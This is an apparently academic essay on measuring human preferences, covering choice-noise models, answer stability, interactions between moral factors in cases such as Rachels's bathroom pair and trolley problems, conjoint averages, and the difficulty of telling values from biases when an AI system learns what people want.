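A competing model also counts how much a person has to trade off. Shubatt and Yang (2024), in *Tradeoffs and Comparison Complexity*, a paper they revised in October 2026, propose that the ease of a comparison depends on the ratio

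|V_A − V_B| / D,

where D is the dissimilarity of the options. To calculate D, take each attribute's contribution to the difference in value, drop any minus signs and add them up. The ratio is 1 if every difference favors the same option, and it approaches 0 as the advantages and disadvantages balance.

In the kidney example, the contributions are 1.6 for waiting, −0.6 for children and −0.3 for rejection risk. The difference in value is 0.7 and D is 2.5, so the ratio is 0.28. After the edit, only the contributions for children and rejection risk remain, and both favor Patient B. The difference in value is then −0.9 and D is 0.9, so the ratio is 1, which makes this the easiest kind of comparison.

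The next table compares the two models. It converts ratios to probabilities using a curve that Shubatt and Yang fitted to choices between phone plans, so the last column is only illustrative for kidneys.

| Comparison | Difference in value | D | Chance of choosing A, logit model | Chance of choosing A, ratio model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.7 | 2.5 | 67% | 72% |
| Original with every difference doubled | 1.4 | 5.0 | 80% | 72% |
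| Edited, with equal waiting times | −0.9 | 0.9 | 29% | 9% |
| A has waited one year longer, all else equal | 0.4 | 0.4 | 60% | 91% |
| A has waited one day longer, all else equal | 0.001 | 0.001 | 50% | 91% |

Someone who answers the original and the edited comparison once each has about a two-thirds chance of choosing A and then B in the ratio model, and a little under half in the logit model. The models differ most in the last row. With a difference of one day, each option has a 50% chance of being chosen in the logit model, while in the ratio model the choice is as easy as any other comparison without trade-offs.

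In the ratio model, two options that differ in one attribute always have a ratio of 1, whatever that attribute's weight. A few answers would therefore show whether the attribute counts for or against an option, even when the difference is tiny, but collecting more would not show how much it counts. Measuring the weight would require comparisons in which the attribute is traded off against others. Both models give each option a 50% chance of being chosen when the two are equal in value, so bisection and titration look for the same indifference point under either model.

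### Tests of the two models

The kidney studies don't show which model is right, because the pairs with clear differences in value also had few trade-offs. One uncontroversial pair in the study by Boerstler and colleagues differed in all five features, as the controversial pairs did, yet people's answers to it were 99% stable, so the number of differences is a poor guide to difficulty. But four of the five features favored the same patient, so both models predict an easy choice.

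Shubatt and Yang used choices between phone plans to separate the two explanations. A plan at $11 a month and $3.45 per gigabyte is easy to compare with one at $10.95 and $4.45, because the monthly prices differ by only five cents. The second plan is harder to compare with one at $32 a month and $1.60 per gigabyte. Participants chose for an imaginary customer with known data use and could earn a bonus based on how much they saved the customer, so every question had a correct answer. Each person made 50 choices, including ten repeats.

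People contradicted themselves on about 5% of repeated questions when the options involved almost no trade-offs, and more than four times as often at the lowest ratios. This relationship did not change after adjusting for the difference in cost between the plans. People were also slower, less confident and more often wrong when the ratio was low.

The pattern was similar for choices between payments at different dates. For lotteries, Shubatt and Yang used existing data on nearly 10,000 problems, in which inconsistency rose from 16% to nearly 30%. Across the three kinds of choice, people were about 15 percentage points more likely to contradict themselves on the problems with the most trade-offs than on those with the fewest. The repeated lottery questions came back to back, so people can be inconsistent even with little time to forget.

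Another comparison changes only the model of noise and keeps the assumptions about value the same. With logit noise, a standard model of time preferences explained 76% of the variation in how often people chose each option, and with the ratio it explained 89%. For lotteries, the figures were 54% and 72%. The ratio versions had one more adjustable parameter, but that seems too little to explain gains this large.

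The logit model explained almost none of the variation in the phone-plan data, but this is a weaker test of the model than it appears. In the model, only the difference in value between plans matters, and the designers had kept that difference within a narrow range, so the model could predict little variation in choices. In problems with two attributes, the cheaper plan was always worth either about $3.84 or about $5.76 more in bonus. The narrow range also meant that the experiment did not test very small differences in one attribute, the case in which the two models disagree most.

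### Where each model should fail

The logit model should fail when a small advantage is obvious. Few people offered a choice between $10.00 and $10.01 on the same terms would choose at random. Shubatt and Yang have some evidence from phone-plan choices. People chose wrongly 4.5% of the time in 12 problems where one plan was at least as good in every respect, and 12.3% of the time in 13 problems with trade-offs. A rival measure of dissimilarity, based on straight-line distance, implied that the problems with trade-offs should be easier.

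The ratio model should fail when people can't perceive the difference or don't think it matters. The owner of the household robot could not tell 4.9 from 5.1 meters per second, although speed was the only thing that differed. A survey respondent would notice one extra day on a waiting list, but might regard the two patients as equal and pick either. Shubatt and Yang acknowledge that their model suits settings where the ranking on each attribute is obvious, and that some clear advantages are easier to see than others. In their lottery data, 19% of the problems with a clearly better option had choice rates significantly different from the average for such problems, compared with none in the phone-plan and payment data.

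So the ratio model probably predicts the noise in a minimal contrast better than the logit model does when the attribute is given as a number, such as years of waiting. For qualities such as the tone of a chatbot's response, people have to detect the difference before they can weigh it, so small contrasts may be as noisy as the logit model predicts.

Both models treat noise in a choice between two options as unbiased, meaning that people choose the better option more often than the worse one. Repetition helps in that case, but not if difficulty pushes answers in one direction. *A distance-based theory of lottery complexity* (Principi, 2026) cites substantial evidence that people systematically undervalue complex options. Someone with that tendency could choose the simpler option in all five repetitions and look perfectly stable.

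Price lists can also turn noise into bias. In Shubatt and Yang's model, a person who finds a lottery hard to compare with sums of money puts its value too near the middle of the list. In their experiment with 151 people, most chose safer lotteries, such as a 94% chance of $4.75, over riskier ones, such as a 19% chance of $23.50. Yet when they priced the same lotteries in dollars, they gave the riskier ones higher values on average. The reversal disappeared when people instead gave the chance of winning $24 that they considered as good as each lottery. The error in an indifference point from a price list can therefore depend on the list's units, and averaging repeated answers would not correct it.

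### Noise or a change of mind

A person's settled answer may change over days or weeks. Response stability can't detect this, because someone who chose A five times and then B five times is 50% stable, and so is someone who alternated. The order of the answers is more informative. Five As and five Bs can occur in 252 orders, and only two of those have a single switch between A and B. If the order were random, the probability of a single switch would be less than 1%.

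A real change of mind should also make answers agree more within a session than between sessions, whereas pure noise would affect both equally. Memory and mood would produce the same pattern as a change of mind, so this check is suggestive at best. A more direct test for a situation contrast is to ask the original question again after the edited one. If the person returns to their first answer, the edit is the more likely explanation for the difference. If they keep the new answer, they may have changed their mind in the meantime. A single return could still be luck, so this sequence needs repetition too.

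Researchers can also compare trade-off weights over time. Keswani and colleagues fitted a separate model to each person's answers in each session and measured how often two sessions' models agreed on 10,000 random comparisons, after correcting for chance. Agreement fell as the time between sessions grew. Constant noise would not produce this decline, so it is evidence that people's weights changed, but the correlation between agreement and elapsed time was weak (−0.12).

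Two models of the same person, each fitted to 60 answers, will differ somewhat even if the person hasn't changed. To allow for this, Boerstler and colleagues simulated respondents who applied one fixed rule. In the second study, models of the same simulated respondent from different sessions agreed on 89% of comparisons. The figure was 80% for real people and 73% for models of two different people. They conclude that people change how they decide. But the simulated respondents made no errors, so noisy answers from people with constant weights could explain some or all of the gap between 89% and 80%. Simulated respondents with fixed weights and realistic noise would be a fairer baseline.

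Instability also limits how well an AI system can predict a person's choices. Keswani and colleagues divided participants at the median, both on response stability and on agreement between their session models. A neural network trained on each person's own answers had an error rate 16 points higher for the 153 people who were unstable on both measures than for the 147 who were stable on both. The gap was 5 points for a version of GPT-2 trained on everyone's answers, but this model made more errors than the individually trained networks in every group.

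Some of the extra error is unavoidable, because even a model that had all of a person's settled answers would fail to predict the slips. But slips at a constant rate would not make predictions worse over time. In three of four tests, errors among the people who were unstable on both measures increased with the number of questions since training.

Even a real change in the weights may not be a change in values. The people with stable answers relied more and more on whichever feature mattered most to them. Keswani and colleagues suggest that these people may have been tired and looking for a shortcut, or may have worked out what they thought by making many choices. A developer should presumably prefer the early answers if people were tired, but the late ones if they were working out their views. Both explanations fit the same choices, so the researchers recommend asking people for their reasons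 as well. They also suggest showing people their own inconsistent answers, which would let them say which answer they stand by.

Some people may have no settled answer. Boerstler and colleagues point out that a person who is indifferent between two patients can choose differently on different days while following the same principles. Their inconsistency then shows that the comparison is near their indifference point, so discarding unstable answers would remove some of the most useful comparisons.

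### Disagreement between people

Many datasets contain only one answer per person to each question, and the answers to the two sides of a situation contrast may come from different people. A difference between those answers is then weak evidence that anyone would change their answer if the situation changed.

In the second study by Boerstler and colleagues, 52.9% of answers to one of the controversial pairs favored Patient A and 47.1% favored Patient B, and the average person was 86.4% stable on it. Most people had a fairly settled view, but they disagreed with each other. Two randomly chosen people would give different answers about half the time, while two answers from the same person would differ no more than about a quarter of the time. If one person judged the original pair and another judged an edited version, the edit would appear to switch the answer about half the time even if it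 affected nobody.

Large groups remove this problem for averages but not for individuals. Suppose that 60% of one randomly chosen group pick A in the original comparison, and 40% of another pick A in the edited version. The edit evidently had an effect. Perhaps one person in five moved from A to B and nobody moved the other way. Or everyone may have switched, 60% from A to B and 40% from B to A. Or perhaps nobody's settled answer changed, but the people who favor A went from choosing it every time to choosing it two times in three. These possibilities imply very different trade-offs, and a researcher needs repeated answers to both versions from the same people to tell them apart.

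## What changing one factor shows when factors interact

Even a perfectly reliable answer to a minimal contrast shows only how a factor affected one choice in one setting. Someone choosing between two equally ill kidney patients might favor the one with two children, but the children might make no difference if one patient will die within a week. This would be an *interaction*, meaning that the effect of one factor depends on the level of another. Interactions are a particular problem in moral philosophy, where writers often use a single pair of imaginary cases to decide whether a factor matters in general.

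### Smith, Jones and the contrast strategy

The best-known pair of cases comes from Rachels's *Active and Passive Euthanasia* (1975). The American Medical Association had recently endorsed the view that doctors may sometimes let a patient die but may never kill one. Rachels thought people accept this view partly because they believe killing is worse in itself than letting die. He tested that belief by imagining two men who will each inherit a fortune if a six-year-old cousin dies.

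Smith drowns the child in the bath. Jones sneaks into the bathroom planning to do the same, but the child slips, hits his head and falls face down in the water. Jones stands ready to push the child's head back under, but he doesn't need to, and he watches the child drown.

Both men have the same motive and aim, and both children die. Rachels thinks that neither man behaved better and that "I only let him die" would be no defense. He concludes that the difference between killing and letting die "does not, in itself, make a moral difference", so a doctor who gives a lethal injection for humane reasons is in the same moral position as one who withholds treatment for humane reasons.

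Rachels also explains why so many people think killing is in itself worse than letting die. Most killings we hear about are murders, while most of the people we hear of letting someone die are doctors with humane motives. Motive is therefore a confound in everyday experience, and the two bathroom cases remove it by giving both men the same motive.

Philosophers call this method the *contrast strategy*, or the bare-difference argument. It depends on the assumption, usually unstated, that if killing were worse in itself, it would be worse in this pair too.

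### Kagan's objection

Shelly Kagan attacked that step in *The Additive Fallacy* (1988). According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm*, the contrast strategy assumes that a morally relevant factor makes a difference in every pair of cases where it alone varies. This would be true if each factor added a fixed amount to an act's moral status. Killing would then add the same amount of wrongness wherever it occurred, and a single pair of cases would be enough to measure it. But Kagan asks why the factors should add up. If they multiplied, for example, one factor could double the effect of another or reduce it to zero.

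Kagan also points out that different pairs give contradictory results. Woollard (2012), in *The Doctrine of Doing and Allowing II*, illustrates this with a mountain rescue worker who is driving two badly injured men to hospital. Both will die if they arrive late. In one version, a boulder is rolling towards a third man, Charlie, who is trapped, and the rescuer drives on without stopping to free him. In the other, the boulder blocks the road, and the rescuer pushes it towards Charlie to get past. Charlie dies and the other two live in both versions, but Woollard finds it clearly permissible to drive on and clearly impermissible to push the boulder.

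If one pair of cases could show whether killing is worse than letting die in general, Rachels's pair would show that it isn't, and Woollard's would show that it is. The two inferences have the same form but contradictory conclusions, so neither is valid.

The following table gives invented scores for how wrong each act is, from 0 to 10:

| | Letting die | Killing | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| To inherit money | 9 | 9 | 0 |
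| To save two other people | 0 | 6 | 6 |

Rachels's pair is the top row and Woollard's is the bottom row. In an additive model, killing has to add the same amount in both rows. The closest fit adds 3, but its predictions are all wrong by 1.5, and it puts killing for money at 10.5, which is off the scale. The size of the interaction is the difference between the amounts killing actually adds in the two rows, which is 6 here.

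In some cases an additive model cannot even get the decisions right. In *A dilemma for reasons additivity*, Keeling discusses someone deciding whether to go for a run. Heat alone is a reason to stay at home, and so is rain alone, but the two together are less unpleasant than either one. Suppose this person runs only when it is both hot and wet or neither. An additive model could score each factor as 1 if present and −1 if absent, and predict a run when w₁ × heat + w₂ × rain is at least zero. Staying at home on a hot, dry day then requires w₁ − w₂ < 0, and staying at home on a cool, wet day requires w₂ − w₁ < 0. Adding these inequalities gives 0 < 0, so no weights can satisfy both.

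An observer who watched this runner only in dry weather would conclude that heat counts against running, and one who watched only in wet weather would conclude the opposite.

### Can additivity be rescued?

Keeling notes that defenders of additivity can answer such cases by saying that heat and rain are not the runner's basic reasons. If comfort is what matters, it may have a constant weight even though heat does not. A defender of Rachels could likewise look for deeper factors behind killing and letting die. But a researcher who varies heat is then measuring both how heat affects comfort and how much comfort matters, and cannot separate the two with a single pair.

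In *The Significance of Value Additivity*, Brown (2020) replies that Kagan has refuted only a naive form of additivity, in which the parts of a situation overlap and some value is counted twice. Brown shows that if the parts don't overlap, values can add up even on Kant's view that happiness makes a virtuous person's situation better and a vicious person's worse.

For the table above, the parts could be four statements, each of which rules out one of the four acts. The two statements that rule out an act done for money get −1 each, the one that rules out letting Charlie die gets 8, and the one that rules out killing him gets 2. Three of the statements are true of each act, and their values add up to its score. For killing Charlie, the sum is −1 − 1 + 8 = 6. This keeps the scores additive but doesn't support Rachels's argument. The method uses four numbers to describe four scores, so the scores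 in the bottom row can't be inferred from those in the top row.

In *Killing, letting die and the bare difference argument*, Perrett (1996) defends Rachels's inference as a claim about what matters in itself. If a factor matters in itself only when it matters regardless of context, one pair in which it makes no difference is enough to show that it doesn't. On that reading, though, killing could still be worse than letting die in many contexts, possibly including hospitals, so Rachels could no longer draw his conclusion about doctors.

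### What the bathroom pair leaves out

Some apparent interactions arise because responses are already near the end of a scale. In the logit choice model, an advantage of 1 raises the probability of a choice from 50% to 73%, but from 95% to only 98%, although the weight is the same. Murdering a child for money is already close to the worst thing most people can think of, so people may not notice what the killing itself adds. Woollard cites Richard Trammell's comparison with two wines that taste alike once both contain green persimmon juice, even though the wines may still differ.

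Rachels may also have asked the wrong question about the pair. Warren Quinn, whose argument both Woollard and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describe, holds that killing is harder to justify than letting die. That does not imply that an unjustified killing is worse than an unjustified letting die. The police need less justification to enter a home than other people do, yet an unjustified police break-in is, if anything, worse than an ordinary burglary. Quinn's claim concerns how much good it would take to outweigh a harm. The bathroom pair cannot test it, because neither man has any good to weigh against the harm.

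Frances Kamm finds a difference between the same two cases by asking instead whether it would be permissible to kill the man responsible if doing so would bring the child back to life. She thinks it would be permissible to kill Smith, but not Jones.

Räsänen and Häyry (2024), in *Fifty years of killing and letting die*, argue that Rachels showed at most that killing is no worse than letting die when letting die is wrong. People who accept passive euthanasia think that letting the patient die is permissible, so the result does not apply to that case. Räsänen and Häyry illustrate this by comparing lying with silence. One mother tells her son that his bad drawing looks good, and another says nothing, which leaves her son equally happy. Neither mother seems to behave worse than the other. But when a patient asks whether to drink colloidal silver, which could be dangerous, a doctor who lies that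 it is safe seems to behave worse than one who says nothing.

This example shows the opposite pattern from the one about killing. Staying silent is permissible for the mother and wrong for the doctor, yet lying makes a difference only for the doctor. Räsänen and Häyry are right that the contrast doesn't matter equally everywhere, but whether the omission is permissible cannot fully explain when it matters.

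They add that Woollard's pair is also a poor guide to euthanasia, because a doctor who ends a suffering patient's life is not sacrificing one person to save two. A pair that matched euthanasia in every respect would be a pair of euthanasia cases, and people would disagree about those cases as they already disagree about euthanasia.

### Hill, Kopeikin and explaining intuitions away

Scott Hill's *Murdering an Accident Victim* (2018) objects that Smith and Jones differ in a second respect. Jones could either kill the child or let him drown, while Smith never had the second option. Hill therefore describes a man who finds his cousin already drowning and chooses to kill him rather than let him drown. Hill judges this worse than what Jones did, and thinks the best explanation is that killing is worse than letting die.

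However, the man in Hill's case also has a strong wish to do the killing himself. Zak Kopeikin's reply, *Violent Deaths, Vicious Preferences, and Bare-Differences*, removes that wish. Smith and Jones each find the cousin unconscious in the water, don't care whether the child dies by their hand, and flip a coin to decide what to do. Smith gets heads and holds the child under, while Jones gets tails and watches. Kopeikin judges the two acts equally bad, and Hill has the same intuition.

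Each side then has to explain why the other's pair misleads. Hill, in *Error Theories and Bare-Difference Methodology*, argues that the coin hides a real difference by drawing our attention to luck. If one drunk driver mounts the pavement and kills a family, and another mounts an empty pavement, the first seems to have done something worse, but their acts seem more alike once we dwell on the fact that only luck separated them. Kopeikin develops Rachels's explanation, that we have learned to associate killing with murderers.

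Hill finds the explanation about luck stronger than the one about murder reports. There is independent reason to think that dwelling on luck distorts judgments about acts, and most of Rachels's allies should agree, because they think that consequences matter and the drivers' acts had different consequences. The explanation about murder reports could just as well have cause and effect backwards, since newspapers may report killings because readers already consider them worse.

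Kopeikin objects that the coin brings in moral luck only if killing is worse than letting die. Hill accepts this and uses it to argue against the coin cases. If killing is no worse, the acts will seem equal, and if it is worse, the conspicuous luck will make them seem equal anyway. The coin cases therefore can't show whether killing is worse, and are no more informative than the doctor's clear-cut patients were.

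Hill is less convincing about the wish to kill. Kopeikin suspects that Hill has mistaken a bad preference for a bad act. Hill answers that a preference for killing can be worse only if killing is worse, just as insisting on a green T-shirt for a murder doesn't make the murder worse. But a man who goes out of his way to do the killing himself may well enjoy it, and enjoying a death seems bad however it happens.

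Kopeikin also worried that Hill's original killing was more violent than the death it was compared with. Hill replaces the bath with a gas leak. In one version Jones leaves the leak alone, and in the other he repairs it and then releases gas of his own. In another new pair, someone presses buttons over four years and gets $3,400 worth of things like video games, dental work and books. In one version the money could have saved a child's life, and in the other pressing the buttons causes a child to die. Hill finds the conduct permissible in the first version but not in the second. This pair also differs in more than one respect, because the person who lets the child die is spending their own money, while the person who kills is being paid.

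The exchange relies on philosophers' reactions, but an experiment could test Hill's claim about luck. Researchers could write four cases, two of killing and two of letting die, with luck prominent in one of each pair and in the background in the other. If Hill is right, whether the case involves killing or letting die should affect people's judgments more when luck is in the background.

### Trolley cases

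Philosophers and psychologists have studied runaway trolley cases in this way for decades. In Philippa Foot's case, a driver can steer the trolley away from five people and onto a track where it will kill one. Foot thought this was permissible because the driver kills someone either way. Judith Jarvis Thomson changed one factor by giving the choice to a bystander, who would only be letting the five die if he did nothing. Turning the trolley still seemed permissible to most readers, so Foot's explanation failed. Thomson later decided that the bystander should not turn it.

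That result does not show that killing is irrelevant here. In Kamm's version, there are five people on each track, and it is clearly wrong for the bystander to turn the trolley from one group to the other. We can explain the different verdicts without an interaction. Suppose killing counts 2 against turning the trolley and each life saved on balance counts 1 in favor. With one person on the side track, the total is 4 − 2 = 2, and with five it is 0 − 2 = −2. Killing has the same weight in both cases but changes the verdict only when the numbers are equal. So a factor that changes the verdict in one setting and not in another may still have the same weight in both.

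In the footbridge version, the only way to stop the trolley is to drop a man in front of it. *Pushing Moral Buttons* (2009), by Greene, Cushman and colleagues, took this case apart by giving different people different versions:

| How the man falls | Share who approved |
|---|---|
| The agent pushes him by hand | 31% |
| The agent pushes him with a pole | 33% |
| The agent stands near him and opens a trapdoor with a switch | 59% |
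| The agent opens the trapdoor from a distance | 63% |

Touching the man changes approval by 2 points and distance changes it by 4, but replacing the pole with a switch changes it by 26. The researchers attributed the larger difference to *personal force*, meaning that the agent's own muscles directly move the victim. They then varied personal force together with intention and found an interaction. Personal force lowered approval only when the agent used the victim as a means of stopping the trolley, not when the harm was a side effect. A researcher who had tested personal force only with side effects would have concluded that people don't care about it.

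### What an average effect measures

Experiments with many factors usually report the average effect of each one. In a *conjoint experiment*, people choose between options whose attributes vary at random, as in the kidney survey. The *average marginal component effect* of an attribute is how much changing the attribute alters the probability that people choose an option, averaged over respondents and the values of the other attributes.

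*The Moral Machine Experiment* (2018), by Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, is probably the largest moral study to use this measure. Visitors to a website from 233 countries and territories made about 40 million decisions about whom a driverless car with failed brakes should hit. The dilemmas varied nine factors, including the number of lives at stake, age, and whether the pedestrians were crossing legally. On average, respondents spared young characters 49 percentage points more often than elderly ones. The factor with the smallest average effect was whether the car would have to swerve, which resembles the difference between killing and letting die.

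A factor can have a small average effect but a large effect in some dilemmas. In the table of invented scores, killing adds 0 in the inheritance row and 6 in the other, so its average effect is 3 if both rows are equally common, but only 0.6 if nine cases in ten are about inheritance. The average depends on which situations the researcher included, as well as on people's values, so it can be badly off when applied to a different mix of situations.

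An average also hides disagreement between people. The preference for the young, for example, was much weaker in a group of mostly Asian countries.

The average effect can even have the opposite sign from most people's preference, because it reflects both how many people hold a preference and how strongly they hold it. Suppose an attribute makes 60% of respondents more likely to choose an option by 10 points and the other 40% less likely by 40 points. The average effect is 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 40 = −10 points, although most respondents like the attribute. Abramson, Koçak and Magazinnik make this criticism of conjoint studies of voters in *What Do We Learn about Voter Preferences from Conjoint Experiments?* (2022).

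### A trade-off study with repeated answers

It is easier to see what produces an average when each person judges many related cases. In *A moral trade-off system produces intuitive judgments that are rational and coherent*, Guzmán, Barbato and colleagues (2022) asked 1,745 American adults how a country certain to win a war should end it. Bombing civilians would make the enemy surrender sooner and save soldiers on both sides. In one scenario, 6 million soldiers would die without any bombing, and saving all of them would require the deaths of 4 million civilians. Respondents could also choose options between these two extremes.

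Each person judged 21 scenarios, in which between 1.17 and 7 soldiers survived for every civilian killed. They judged each one in two versions, in random order. In the baseline version, the civilians had opposed the war and the soldiers were conscripts. In the other version, either the civilians supported the war (for 845 participants) or the soldiers had volunteered (for 900).

Guzmán and colleagues summarized the average answers with a two-parameter function. The weight on civilian lives, which ranges from 0 to 1, was 0.61 in the baseline, 0.49 when the civilians supported the war and 0.80 when the soldiers had volunteered. The elasticity of substitution, which measures how strongly answers respond to the number of soldiers saved per civilian, was about 2 in all three versions.

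The second result bears directly on interaction. Write α for the weight on civilians, σ for the elasticity and r for the number of soldiers saved per civilian killed. Maximizing the function gives

share of soldiers saved / share not saved = r^(σ − 1) × (1 − α)/α.

On a logarithmic scale, the right-hand side is a sum of one term for r and one for α. If σ stays the same, then learning that the soldiers volunteered shifts the answer by the same amount at every value of r. The fitted values imply these shares of soldiers saved:

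| Soldiers saved per civilian killed | Civilians supported the war | Baseline | Soldiers volunteered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 67% | 56% | 32% |
| 7 | 88% | 81% | 58% |

The soldiers' consent lowers the share by 24 points in the top row and 23 in the bottom row. So for the average respondent, a contrast at one exchange rate would have predicted the contrast at the others well, at least for these two factors.

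The average doesn't describe a typical person's answers, though. In the baseline version, 17% of people sacrificed all the civilians in every scenario, and 14% never sacrificed any. These two groups partly cancel out in the average. Another 64% chose an intermediate solution at least once, and the remaining 6% or so alternated between the extremes. When the soldiers had volunteered, the share who never sacrificed civilians rose to 36%, and the share who always sacrificed all of them fell to 10%.

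Most individuals were also consistent. An inconsistency occurs when some of a person's choices imply that one outcome is better than another, and other choices imply the reverse. In the baseline, 71% of people had no inconsistencies, while simulated respondents who answered at random had a median of 61 inconsistencies. People who always pick the same extreme cannot be inconsistent, but 59% of those who compromised also had none.

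Guzmán and colleagues infer that an unconscious system weighs the two values, and argue that no inflexible rule could produce consistent compromises. The claim about rules seems too strong. Always sacrificing half the civilians is an inflexible rule, and apart from rounding it is consistent, because it always maximizes the number of surviving civilians multiplied by the number of surviving soldiers. This rule doesn't depend on how many soldiers each civilian's death saves. The average respondent did take that number into account, but some of the consistent compromisers may have used this rule or a similar one.

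The study did not include a version in which the civilians supported the war and the soldiers had volunteered, so we cannot tell whether the two kinds of consent interact. If their effects added on the logarithmic scale, the weight on civilians would be about 0.71. But respondents might treat two willing groups the same as two unwilling ones, and the weight would then return to 0.61.

### What a factorial design adds and what it costs

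A *full factorial design* includes every combination of the factors, so it contains a minimal contrast for each factor at every setting of the others. Unlike a single pair, it can show that killing makes no difference in one row and a large difference in another.

Each added yes-or-no factor doubles the number of possible situations, so n factors make 2ⁿ situations. The eight features in the kidney survey would make 256 kinds of patient if each had two values and 6,561 if each had three. Twenty yes-or-no factors make more than a million situations. There are fewer interactions between pairs of factors, 28 for eight factors and 190 for twenty, but larger groups can interact as well.

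Interactions are also harder to measure than average effects. Suppose N answers are spread evenly over the four cells of a two-by-two table, and each answer has variance s². The average effect of a factor compares two halves of the data, so its variance is 4s²/N. The interaction is a difference between two differences, each based on half the data, so its variance is 16s²/N. Measuring the interaction as precisely as the average effect therefore takes four times as many answers. If the interaction is half as large as the average effect, detecting it as reliably takes sixteen times as many.

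Researchers often save effort by using a *fractional* design, which leaves out some combinations of factors, but this brings back a form of Kagan's problem. With three factors, a half-size design might use the three situations in which exactly one factor is present and the one in which all three are. Whenever the third factor is present in this design, the first two are either both present or both absent. The third factor's apparent effect could therefore be an interaction between the first two, and researchers can rule this out only by assuming that those two don't interact.

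Someone who cares about only one factor can do less work by repeating the same one-factor edit in randomly chosen settings. Suppose that killing makes a difference in only one setting in ten. If the judgments are reliable, the chance of missing this is 90% with one pair, 35% with ten pairs, and less than 5% with 29. The number of pairs needed does not depend on how many other factors there are. But these pairs may not show which feature of a setting makes killing matter, and finding that out requires varying the other features too.

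## Deciding whether a changed context reveals a value or a bias

In a film scene, someone wonders what to pay for a bar of chocolate and spins a wheel, which stops at either £0.01 or £100. An interviewer then asks the viewer what they would pay for the same bar. The viewer offers £1 after the low number and £3 after the high one. In another pair of scenes, someone bites into the bar and finds that it either contains nuts or doesn't. The viewer offers £3 for the bar with nuts and £1 for the one without.

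This example comes from Stuart Armstrong, who has studied how an AI system could learn what people want. Both pairs are situation contrasts in which the price changes by £2. Yet nearly everyone would call the effect of the wheel a bias, known as *anchoring*, and the effect of the nuts a taste. Repeating the questions would not explain why, because the viewer may give the same answers every time. A feature that affects a choice but not what the person prefers is a *frame*. The wheel seems to be a frame and the nuts don't, but we can't determine that from the prices alone.

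### Looking inside the chooser

Armstrong's account divides the viewer's mind into a modeller and an assessor, which both receive the film as input. The modeller determines which facts are relevant to the question and sends them to the assessor, which returns a price.

After the wheel scene, the modeller sends only the question of what the bar is worth. The assessor's price still depends on the wheel, because the assessor saw the film too. After the other scene, the modeller sends the question and the fact about nuts. Armstrong assumes that any fact the modeller leaves out is irrelevant to what the person values. On that assumption, the wheel's effect is a bias and the effect of the nuts is probably a taste.

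Imagine a second viewer whose modeller passes on the wheel's number but leaves out the nuts. This viewer offers the same prices as the first in all four cases, but prefers prices near the wheel's number and has a bias about nuts. Armstrong accepts this conclusion and adds that such a viewer would not be recognizably human.

The assumption is less convincing for influences that people don't notice. Someone may pay more to a friendly shopkeeper without realizing it, and might approve if they found out, but this would count as a bias under the account. A belief can also look like a taste, because a viewer who took the wheel's number as a clue to the usual price of chocolate would pass the number on.

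Some anchoring may involve using numbers as clues. *Reference Points as Information* (Dean, Enke and colleagues, 2026) models people who are unsure how much they value something but can tell whether it is better or worse than a point of comparison. The model can produce *coherent arbitrariness*, in which an arbitrary number shifts a person's choices but the choices remain consistent with one another. An anchored price would then reflect the person's uncertainty about their own values.

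### Why behavior and simplicity are not enough

In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove that no amount of observed behavior is enough to separate a person's values from their biases without further assumptions. They describe a person by a *reward function*, which scores how good each action is in each situation, and a *planner*, which turns the reward function into behavior and includes all the person's biases. Their proof holds even for an observer who knows what the person would do in every possible situation, including the result of every possible minimal contrast.

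Any reward function at all fits this complete record, provided that the observer may choose the planner freely. Here are five explanations of the prices after the wheel scene:

| What the viewer wants | How the viewer sets a price |
|---|---|
| Chocolate, worth £2 to them | Moves £1 toward the number they just saw |
| Chocolate, and also the pleasure of naming a price near that number | Makes no mistakes |
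| Nothing | Follows a fixed rule, whatever they want |
| To name exactly the prices they do name | Always takes the most rewarding action |
| To avoid naming those prices | Always takes the least rewarding action |

When several explanations fit equally well, scientists usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Every explanation that fits has to generate the person's behavior, so its program can't be much shorter than the shortest program that generates the behavior. The last three explanations in the table need only that shortest program and a few extra lines, so they are about as simple as any explanation that fits can be.

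Choosing the simplest account of a person's behavior doesn't even tell us whether they want something or its opposite. If we reverse the sign of every reward in any sensible account, and have the planner reverse the signs back before using them, the new account predicts the same behavior and is barely longer. But it describes a person who wants the opposite and acts against those wants.

Both results assume a programming language in which steps such as reversing a sign are short, since an artificial language could make any chosen explanation the shortest. They also allow small differences in length, which can matter. If each extra bit halves an explanation's probability, ten extra bits make it about a thousand times less likely. But the proofs don't imply that such differences would favor the sensible account.

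Armstrong and Mindermann expect a preference for simple explanations to favor absurd accounts of a person's values and biases over sensible ones. A sensible account has to state the size of every bias and explain why, for example, anchoring seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. It also depends on judgments about rationality that vary from person to person. They present this part as a conjecture, which they argue for but do not prove.

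*Strong implication of preference uncertainty* compares such accounts with two physical theories that make identical predictions. No data could show which theory is right, but either would serve equally well for prediction. The choice matters for preferences because someone trying to help a person would do opposite things under the two accounts.

In practice, we would try another experiment, such as letting the viewer choose whether to see a number first. A viewer who enjoys matching numbers might ask for a low one, and a viewer who knows about anchoring might prefer to see none. Most people would find the result informative, but only because they already assume that people like to keep their money and are fairly good at doing so. An observer without those assumptions could always explain the result by adding another want or another error.

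### Regret, shared judgments and other values

Armstrong calls such assumptions *normative*, because we use them to choose between explanations that no observation can distinguish. One possible assumption is that people's expressions of regret are accurate. A viewer who learns about the wheel may wish they had not paid £3, while few people would regret paying more for nuts they enjoyed.

But people also hide regret, for instance when a relative gives them a disappointing present. An observer could ask which expressions of regret are sincere, but would then have to decide whether to trust the answers. The essay *Normative assumptions* raises the same problem with training an AI system on a database of known lies, since the labels would also be human statements.

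People's judgments of each other may also help distinguish values from biases. People agree surprisingly often about who is being irrational, presumably because they understand others much as they understand themselves. *Normative assumptions* suggests that rationality is mostly a theory about what should not matter. Nobody thinks it irrational to prefer cereal to curry at breakfast and curry to cereal at lunch, because people accept that the time of day can matter.

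The essay describes three hypothetical experiments in which people pay different amounts for the same product. In the first, they have heard different random numbers. In the second, the seller has complimented or insulted them. In the third, the whole exchange, including their decision, is broadcast to the world. The essay treats the first difference as a bias, the third as perfectly rational, and the second as somewhere in between.

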